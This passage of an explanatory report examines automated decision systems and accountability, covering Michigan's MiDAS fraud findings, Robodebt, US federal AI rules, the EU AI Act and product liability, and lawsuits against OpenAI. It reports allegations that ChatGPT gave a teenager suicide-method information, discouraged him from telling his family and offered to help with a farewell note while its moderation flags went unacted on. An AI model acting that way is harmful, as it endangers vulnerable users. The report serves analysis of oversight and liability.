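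Some claimants may have had more warning than they said. Someone opened the account of Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in one lawsuit, 22 times between the questionnaire and the decision, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails. But ignoring a questionnaire does not show that a person lied to get benefits.

A claimant then had 30 days to appeal. The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts under $500, and four times the overpayment for higher amounts or if the claimant had a previous finding. Interest was 1% a month. If the claimant did not pay, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Cahoo's bill was $7,095 in benefits plus a penalty of $28,380.

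### How many findings were wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases and that 93% of those the state had checked by then were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gave the count as 20,965 out of 22,427 and said the agency and the Department of Labor had done the check. The dissenting judge in the *Cahoo* appeal attributed the check to the state's Auditor General and noted that the 93% figure had since come into question.

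The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports a somewhat lower figure from a larger review, which covered every case that the claimant had not appealed.

| How the agency reached its finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
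| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

The 85% figure is probably the better one for automated findings, because it covers nearly twice as many cases as the 93% figure. By that figure, about 15% of purely automated fraud findings were correct.

The agency said that most people whose fraud findings were reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, and a few of those people may have lied. But even where the overpayment was real, the agency made a serious error by imposing penalties of up to 400% without evidence of intent.

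The agency reviewed 62,784 cases and counted another 4,955 that had gone through appeals, for a total of 67,739. It said these cases involved 49,910 people. The district court refers to 67,740 individuals, but that is probably the number of cases.

Investigators did not solve the problem. Their cases were reversed less often, but investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the comparison does not show how much they helped. Staff could use the same logic trees as MiDAS to decide cases, and they often had the same faulty data. In May 2017, when the review of cases with staff involvement was about half finished, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged wages.

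CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, had recommended that an examiner review the program's decisions, but under its proposal an examiner who disagreed with the program would have needed a manager's approval. This would have made agreeing easier and encouraged automation bias.

The number of decisions made without human involvement is hard to establish. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Justia, 2019) originally alleged that no human took part, but later abandoned that allegation. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of findings might have been fully automatic, but its final review classed 64% of the cases it covered as decided by computer. Depending on the definition, human involvement could include a staff member only recording that a form had not been returned.

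### Warning signs

The clearest warning came from appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports the Auditor General's finding that judges upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. A dismissal does not necessarily mean the claimant was innocent, but an agency with a reliable system would not lose this often. The backlog of all unemployment appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015.

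Other signs included thousands of letters that came back undelivered. According to the dissent in *Cahoo*, an audit found that staff had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the number printed on the fraud notices. Government Technology reports that appeal decisions and internal records suggested problems with the data in MiDAS. The agency could therefore have used appeal decisions to see how often it lost, and the judges' reasons to help find the cause.

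The district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* suggests why this information had little effect. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, received updates at least every two weeks and could order changes. She testified that she knew of no problems beyond "a hiccup here or there". Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director, said he had advised against using the logic trees to find fraud, but the record does not make clear whether he told her, her predecessor or both.

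The agency's aims probably made the warnings easier to dismiss. CSG had advised it to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. Managers who wanted more fraud findings could have seen a sharp rise as success. The agency's operating fund also grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS, according to the dissent.

Appeals also went to a separate hearing system. A judge could cancel one person's penalty, but the rule that had produced it still applied to everyone else. According to the dissent, the agency began sending judges private messages explaining its findings, and removed some judges from fraud appeals after they objected.

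In August 2015, the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases. Moffet-Massey said staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. By then, claimants had sued and the Department of Labor had begun asking questions, which may also have contributed. In September, a federal official told her that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud. She replied that the agency had found no rule against it. In its November report, the department concluded that Michigan had violated federal law.

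A fixed trigger would have depended less on the director's judgement. For example, the agency could have set a rule to suspend collection if judges rejected more than half of its fraud findings in any month.

### Who paid, and who did not

The February 2017 settlement of the first major lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, required the agency to review its automated findings. The agency ultimately agreed to refund about $20.8 million. Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on mismatches identified by a computer. The refunds covered money the state had taken, but did not compensate people for a bankruptcy or a lost home.

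Grant Bauserman sued the state for damages. The agency had told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but it took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. In September it accepted that he had done nothing wrong, and it later returned his money.

The state argued that people could not sue it for damages if it violated their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The majority held that courts can award damages unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenting justices thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test that allows damages in some cases, but thought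 that this case did not meet it.

The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the agency was liable. In October 2022, the state agreed to settle for $20 million. Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) had reported that the case could cover as many as 40,000 people. Split equally among that many people, the settlement would be $500 each before legal costs.

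Cahoo and four other claimants sued officials and contractors in federal court. The judge refused to let them represent everyone accused of fraud through MiDAS, partly because some people had received notices and others had not. The ruling made it much harder to hold anyone responsible for a fault that affected thousands of people in slightly different ways.

In June 2023, the federal appeals court ruled for Moffet-Massey and Geskey, the two officials still in the case. US officials generally have "qualified immunity" from damages unless they violate a right that was already clearly established. The majority agreed that a computer should not make findings about intent. But the four remaining claimants did not lose money until months or years after the fraud findings, and state law let them appeal first. No earlier case had clearly established that the forms were inadequate in those circumstances.

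The dissenting judge thought a jury should decide. She reasoned that the harm occurred when the agency issued the finding, so a later appeal could not make up for a questionnaire that failed to explain the accusation. Her view seems closer to how claimants experienced the system, since an appeal is of little use to someone who does not know about the decision.

The contractors had less protection. FAST Enterprises, which configured the software, and CSG, which managed the project, both argued that the agency had set the policies. The district court found enough evidence that they had helped cause the harm to let the claims continue, and those claims were still pending at the time of the 2023 ruling. A vendor that builds what a public agency orders may therefore have to defend itself in court if the design violates people's rights.

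Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with its Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, the government averaged people's annual income over two-week periods and demanded repayment when the result did not match what they had reported. In November 2019 it conceded in court that an average alone could not prove a debt. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Tribunal members had ruled against averaging years earlier, but the department accepted those rulings only for the individuals concerned and did not appeal to a higher level, where the decisions would have been public. An initial class action produced A$112 million in compensation, as well as refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

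### The federal rule for high-impact AI

US federal agencies now have more specific duties. On April 3, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the executive branch for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to important government services. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including decisions on requests for critical federal benefits.

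Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put minimum practices in place. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless an exception applies. The last column shows how five of the practices might work for a benefit-fraud system.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Application to benefit fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test under conditions that reflect real use, and plan for the risks | Compare averaged wages with actual weekly wages |
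| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, the quality of the data and the likely effects, with an independent review | Ask what evidence of intent the system has |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for poor performance and harm after release | Track reversals, failures to reply and returned mail |
| Human oversight | Give people suitable means to intervene | Let an examiner stop collection |
| Appeal | Offer timely human review and a chance to contest harm, where appropriate | Pause penalties while a person reviews the case |

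Agencies must also train the people who operate these systems and seek feedback from users and the public. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate, so an agency that tracks reversals must decide for itself how many are too many.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report waivers to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary of each one with the reasons. Limited pilot projects can also be exempt. Outsiders can see from the published summaries which practices an agency has waived, but they would need test results and error rates to judge whether the remaining practices work.

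The rule would not have applied to MiDAS because it binds federal agencies, and states run unemployment insurance under federal law. Its definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. A federal agency could therefore build a system like MiDAS without being required to meet these minimum practices, although constitutional rights and benefit laws would still apply. The exclusion keeps ordinary software out of an AI policy, but a mistake harms a claimant just as much when it comes from human-written rules as when it comes from a neural network.

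### Appeals as a monitor

A right of appeal can seem to provide monitoring at little extra cost. The affected person knows the facts, has a reason to object, and brings the error to someone who can correct it. Appeals also produce independent judgements of real decisions, and such judgements are otherwise scarce.

Appeals were a very poor way to catch individual errors in Michigan. Only about 7% of the fraud cases were appealed. If judges had rejected 92% of those findings, in line with the audit, appeals would have corrected about 4,560. The later review reversed about 44,100 findings that nobody had appealed, so appeals would have caught roughly 9% of the wrongful findings. This is only an estimate, because the audit may cover a different period and some of the 92% were dismissals or cases sent back to the agency.

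The same appeals were very useful as a warning about the whole system. At an 8% success rate, the agency would win about two of every 20 appeals. If it had been right half the time, the chance of winning two or fewer out of 20 would have been about one in 5,000. A few weeks of results could have justified an investigation, provided that someone collected them and hearings took place promptly. A backlog of 26,000 cases delays even a strong warning.

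However, the people who appeal are not typical. They have received the notice, understood it and found the time to respond, so they may have stronger cases than others. In Michigan, the reversal rate was higher among appealed cases (92%) than among the rest (70%), though judges and reviewers used different standards. Appellants may also have weaker cases than others if the people with the strongest cases never learn of the decision. Appeals could fall because the system has improved or because its notices are going to the wrong addresses.

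Appeals also provide almost no information about recall, because nobody appeals when the agency overlooks their fraud.

Investigating a random sample of the automated fraud findings that nobody appealed would have shown whether the appealed cases were typical. If staff had fully investigated 100 of these findings and found 85 wrong, the true error rate would probably have been within about seven percentage points of 85%. At three hours a case, this would have taken 300 hours. The agency would have had to contact claimants by phone or through their employers, since another unanswered questionnaire would not have shown whether a finding was correct.

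M-25-21 lists monitoring and appeals as separate practices, so an agency could offer appeals and run technical tests without comparing the results. To use appeals for monitoring, the agency would need to record why each decision changed, check similar cases that nobody had appealed, and give someone the authority to suspend the rule that caused the error.

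## The EU AI Act and the new product liability rules

In the United States, a sepsis alert, a credit model and a federal benefit system come under separate rules, many of which are only advisory. The European Union covers all three kinds of system under one law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. It applies directly in every member state and also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

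In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems before they took effect. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the amended text. Authorities can fine companies that break the Act, but the Act gives injured people no right to damages. Injured people have to claim damages under other laws, including a new directive on defective products.

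### Which uses are high-risk

Medical AI is usually high-risk because of product law. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. A sepsis model would therefore be high-risk. An AI monitor that checks a device's dose recommendations probably would be too, because the amended definition of a safety component covers parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to health.

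Credit, benefit and court systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists them.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk on this basis |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Devices that need an outside assessment | A general chatbot that its provider does not present as medical |
| Credit | Scoring the creditworthiness of individuals | Detecting financial fraud |
| Public benefits | Judging eligibility, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits | A program that only follows human-written rules |
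| Courts | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law | A lawyer's drafting tool |

The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, so Michigan's MiDAS would probably fall outside the Act, as it would outside the US federal memorandum. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* would have had no duties under the Act's high-risk rules either. The position of judges is less clear, because a court that used a general chatbot for legal research might change the chatbot's purpose enough to become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

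An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that sorts benefit applications by language might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so credit scoring will rarely qualify. Providers that use the exemption must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but the law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the member states refused.

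Providers of AI systems for credit, benefits and courts assess their own compliance. For medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body normally checks compliance as part of the assessment that device law already requires.

### Medical devices after the amendment

Negotiators expected to agree on the amendment in late April 2026 but could not settle how to treat products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final text moved machinery to a part of the Act's product list where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. Medical devices stayed where they were, so their manufacturers must comply with both the AI Act and device law.

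The amendment may still reduce the overlap. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. Risk management is an obvious candidate, because device manufacturers already have to do it. Human oversight seems a weaker candidate. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states in its recitals that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, which general product rules may not cover. Until the Commission acts, manufacturers can combine the paperwork for the two laws but cannot skip any of the duties.

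### The monitoring duties

The Act sets no maximum miss rate for these systems. Under Article 9, the provider must test its system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set in advance, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The duties that follow determine what the provider and deployer can learn once the system is in use.

**Logs (Article 12).** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification but not for medicine, credit or benefits. A provider might therefore log every alert but omit scores below the alert threshold, which an investigator would need after the system missed a case. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different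 period.

**Human oversight (Article 14).** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice appeared to mislead even physicians with AI training in the Pakistani trial. The Act does not require a person to approve each output, except that two people must usually confirm a biometric identification. Supervision "on the loop" could therefore satisfy Article 14, although EU data protection law separately restricts important decisions made without human involvement.

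**Accuracy (Article 15).** The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metrics in the instructions. The provider chooses the metrics, so a deployer that receives only an overall accuracy figure should also ask for recall and the false-positive rate. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. If a hospital treats too few patients from one group to measure recall for them itself, these figures could help.

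**The deployer's duties (Article 26).** A hospital, bank or agency must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with enough training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. An agency that lost appeals as often as Michigan's did would have had such a reason. Article 26 makes no exception for a system whose suspension might do more harm than its use, so a hospital should plan in advance how staff will find septic patients with the alerts switched off.

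Before they first use an Annex III system, public bodies and lenders must also assess its effects on fundamental rights and plan how they will handle complaints.

**Post-market monitoring (Article 72).** The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. This is stricter than the US approach to medical devices, where AI-specific advice on monitoring is not binding. But a company that sells a sepsis model, for example, only knows which patients developed sepsis if hospitals tell it. Deployers are expected to supply information "where relevant", but the Act does not specify which outcomes they must share, so the provider needs to specify them in its contracts.

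The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for monitoring plans. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. Legislators wanted to let providers adapt their plans to their own organisations, but this may make it harder for authorities to compare providers' miss rates.

**Serious incidents (Article 73).** An incident is serious if the AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following results. The provider must report the incident as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadline in the table.

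| Result | Deadline after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

A provider that suspects a link between its system and a death must report it immediately. It can send an incomplete report first and add details later. It must also investigate, but it has to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Retraining a model, even with good intentions, could destroy the evidence of why it failed.

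For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Device law separately requires reports of deaths and injuries, with similar deadlines. Wrongly refusing credit would not normally be a serious incident unless it broke a law such as a ban on discrimination.

As in the United States, missed cases go unreported if nobody notices them. Article 72 could help if the provider's monitoring plan includes a search for missed cases, such as comparing low scores with later diagnoses. A plan that relied on complaints would find very few of them.

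### What banks can satisfy through financial rules

Banks already have to follow EU rules on internal governance, and the Act lets them use these to meet some of its duties.

| Duty | What a bank may do |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Rely on its financial governance rules, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting |
| Monitoring as a deployer | Rely on its financial governance rules |
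| Logs and technical documents | Keep them with its existing financial records |
| Post-market monitoring as a provider | Build it into an existing system, if protection is equivalent |
| Incident reports | Report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act, if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties |

The bank's financial supervisor normally enforces the Act as well, so the bank does not have to deal with two authorities on the same model. The bank must still meet the requirements on accuracy, human oversight and the content of logs. The exemption for deployers refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so a bank would be unwise to assume it also removes the duties to report danger and suspend the system.

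This arrangement avoids duplicate work but, like the 2026 US guidance on model risk, it could lead a bank to overlook mistakes that hurt applicants but cost the bank little. That risk will depend largely on whether supervisors treat harm to applicants as part of good governance.

### Harmonised standards and the delay

Words such as "appropriate" leave providers unsure how accurate a system has to be or how much a log must contain. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to specify these details. They take legal effect when their references appear in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", so authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

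Providers do not have to use the standards, but a provider that doesn't must justify its own methods and risk an authority disagreeing. If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications" with the same effect. In October 2026 the only harmonised standard under the Act was EN 18286, on quality management, so providers had none for accuracy, logs or human oversight.

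The EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, mainly because standards were lacking. The duties for Annex III systems now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027.

Supporters of the delay argued that companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance without knowing what the authorities would accept. Many countries had also been slow to set up those authorities. Legislators warn in the recitals that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly. A small company might have paid for tests and documents in 2026, then had to repeat the work when the standards appeared. Larger firms could probably have afforded this more easily, so an early start might have favoured them.

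But the delay leaves people without these protections for another 12 to 16 months while banks and hospitals continue to use the systems. Some of the postponed duties also need no technical standard. A benefits agency can keep its logs for six months, give a trained employee authority to intervene, or suspend a system that is harming people without one. The argument for delay is much stronger for accuracy, which is hard to test without agreed methods. Legislators could have postponed only the technical requirements for providers and started the simpler duties of deployers on time, although deployers would then have lacked the instructions that providers must supply.

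The formal delay covers only Articles 6 to 27, excluding the Commission's duty to issue guidelines. Articles 72 and 73, on post-market monitoring and incidents, are not postponed, but they will probably have little effect until the new dates because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to meet the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after it. According to the recitals, this exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each copy. A company that first sold a sepsis model in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it to new hospitals for years without meeting those rules.

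This is a serious gap for output monitoring, because an unchanged model can still drift. The rule also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements, because these could trigger the full duties. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030. That date appears in an article of the Act on systems already on the market, although Cooley presents it as an extension for public-sector systems in general. A benefits agency that buys a new type of system in 2028 should therefore assume that the duties apply at once.

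### Software as a product

Once the duties apply, breaking most of them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The fine does not go to the person harmed, but they may be able to claim compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026.

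The new directive covers products marketed from 9 December. Products marketed earlier remain under the old directive, which dates from 1985. As first published, the new directive applied only to products marketed "after 9 December", so neither directive covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

The new directive states that software is a product, a question US courts have not settled. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A vendor that supplies a guardrail model for someone else's product can be liable as the maker of a defective component. A hospital that builds its own AI system also counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

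Under the directive, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", as is the case for many output monitors, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it.

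### A wrong dose

Suppose a company starts selling a dosing assistant to EU hospitals in 2029. The assistant is a medical device and contains a guardrail model from another vendor. It recommends ten times the correct dose for a child, the guardrail does not block it, and a nurse gives that dose. The child suffers kidney damage.

The directive clearly covers this injury, and the family can sue both companies. Proving the defect is harder, because the family cannot see how the assistant works. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a company they have sued to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court will presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

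- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that protects against this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

A tenfold overdose could well be an obvious malfunction. The family might also show that the assistant did not meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement. If the company had first sold the assistant in July 2028 and never changed its design, that requirement would not apply, but the family could still rely on device law.

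The logs may also be gone by the time the family asks for them. The family has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable, but the AI Act generally requires companies to keep logs for only six months. A company that lawfully deleted its logs cannot hand them over, and a court may decide that it has not failed to disclose them. The hospital may have its own logs, but this duty of disclosure applies only to defendants. The family's lawyer should ask both companies and the hospital to preserve their records immediately.

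If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume whichever the family has shown to be likely. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions.

The guardrail vendor might argue that no monitor is perfect and that, if it accurately declared that its model catches 99.9% of excessive doses, the hospital should have expected it to miss one in a thousand. The family could answer that patients are entitled to expect protection from a tenfold overdose, which is much easier to catch than a slightly high dose. The directive does not settle this, because a failure to prevent damage is only one of the circumstances the court must weigh.

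A 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice under the old directive may help the family. The court held that a pacemaker could count as defective if pacemakers of the same type had an abnormally high risk of failure, even without proof that the individual device was faulty. Every copy of a guardrail model normally has the same weights, so tests showing an unusual number of missed overdoses could be strong evidence that every copy is defective.

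Once the family has proved a defect, the court will presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect, as it probably is here. The companies then have several possible defences:

| Defence | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The defect arose after the sale | Fails if it came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time | Possible, but some countries may exclude it, and it is weak if a larger test would have revealed the problem |
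| The nurse should have noticed | Does not reduce what the companies owe the child |
| The contract limits liability | Has no effect on the child's claim |

The first row matters for AI because a vendor may update a model many times after selling it. It could also cover some cases of drift. If a change in the hospital's patients made the assistant unsafe, the manufacturer may be liable for not supplying a necessary update that it could have supplied.

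The result could differ if the guardrail had flagged the dose and nobody at the hospital had read the alert. The product may have worked as it should, and the family would have to sue the hospital under national law, which usually requires proving negligence. But they might still have a claim against the manufacturer if its product had buried the alert in a long list, like Citigroup's 711-line pop-up, because the court also considers a product's design.

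### A wrong refusal of credit

Suppose a bank's AI system confuses an applicant with someone else and refuses a three-year, €10,000 car loan at 6% interest. The applicant borrows from another lender at 12% and pays about €1,000 more in total.

The product liability claim fails even if the applicant can prove the mistake, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. It also covers financial losses that result from such damage, such as wages lost after an injury. Injury includes medically recognised psychological illness, but an applicant who became ill after the refusal would still have to show that the scoring system lacked the *safety* people can expect, which would be difficult.

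The AI Act will give the loan applicant a right to an explanation of the decision and allows a complaint to the authorities, but neither leads to compensation. Since November 20, 2026, EU consumer credit rules have also let the applicant ask for a person to review an automated assessment. A review might get the loan approved if the applicant asks for it before borrowing elsewhere.

The best way to recover the €1,000 is probably through data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and allows compensation for financial loss. The claim works here because the bank used the wrong person's data. If the data had been correct and the model had predicted poorly, the applicant might have no breach to base a claim on. Someone wrongly refused a public benefit has a similar problem, and would usually have to appeal against the decision or sue the state under national law.

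The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

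The withdrawal matters most for harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as financial loss and discrimination without physical injury. Claims for these harms fall under 27 national liability systems, and claimants usually have to prove both fault and causation without special help. The withdrawn directive would have made it easier for the applicant to find out why the system had refused the loan. It would not have guaranteed them any money, because they would still have had to show that the bank was at fault, and some countries restrict compensation for purely financial loss.

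## Flagged conversations: the lawsuits against OpenAI

If a guardrail flags a dangerous answer and nobody reads the alert, a court has to consider what the company knew and should have done, as well as whether the product worked. Two groups of US lawsuits against OpenAI raise these questions. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of messages in his conversations with ChatGPT and that nobody intervened. Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing because OpenAI banned the shooter's account about eight months before the attack but did not tell the police. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable in either case.

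### The Raine family's allegations

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the Raines want damages and court orders requiring age verification and parental controls.

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, gives a fuller account. Adam, who was 16, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to help with a farewell note.

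The family also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which runs behind the chatbot, scored every message and uploaded image for self-harm and other categories. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the family, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

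The lawyers do not specify whether the 377 messages were Adam's, ChatGPT's, or both. They present the flags as a record of his crisis, which suggests that many were his. Flags on Adam's messages would be evidence that a user was in danger, whereas flags on ChatGPT's replies would mean that OpenAI's own monitor had identified dangerous outputs. OpenAI could have blocked those outputs without contacting anyone or revealing anything about him.

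The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software missed a final warning after the company had failed to act on many earlier ones. Hours before his death, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and the software allegedly gave it a self-harm score of 0%. ChatGPT's reply suggests that the chatbot had recognised what he intended. A classifier that scores one image at a time cannot use months of earlier messages, and the family alleges that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations but did not use that ability to protect him.

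Other allegations concern the chatbot's design. The family says that in May 2024 OpenAI stopped instructing ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it to keep the conversation going. In February 2025 the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations", while ChatGPT still refused outright to reproduce copyrighted books.

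The family's lawyers also compare two sets of test results that OpenAI published alongside a later model. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a 100% success rate on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in longer conversations. The second test may also have used harder questions, so length might not explain the whole drop. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", which supports the family's general point but doesn't establish what happened to Adam.

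### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal, the company called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it and that people he had asked for help had ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI had blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use.

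Both sides' figures could be right. The family counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, and some of ChatGPT's mentions may have been part of the referrals to help. The referrals are good evidence that one safeguard worked at least some of the time. They don't show whether a harmful reply followed a referral, or how often a dangerous message received a safe reply, which is the figure that matters. A hundred referrals could also mean that referrals weren't working and that Adam needed a different response.

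### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, at her home and the local secondary school, and then killed herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but that she had opened another. Altman later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

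OpenAI said after the shooting that it had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the account in 2025. It decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

British Columbia's government gives a more damaging account in the lawsuit it filed in California in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Nobody has yet proved this in court. Both accounts could be true if the leaders overruled the reviewers because they applied the threshold more strictly. Records of that discussion would probably be the most important evidence in the case.

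Requiring a threat to be "imminent" protects many people who write about violence and never intend to commit it, but someone who is still months away from an attack may not meet that threshold, however serious the plan is. A ban may stop a person from using a service, but it does not make them less dangerous, and here it did not even keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has since promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to improve its procedures for referring threats to police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

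The litigation has grown quickly to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it left mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss. The company argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. The province replied that the decision not to call the police was made in the United States.

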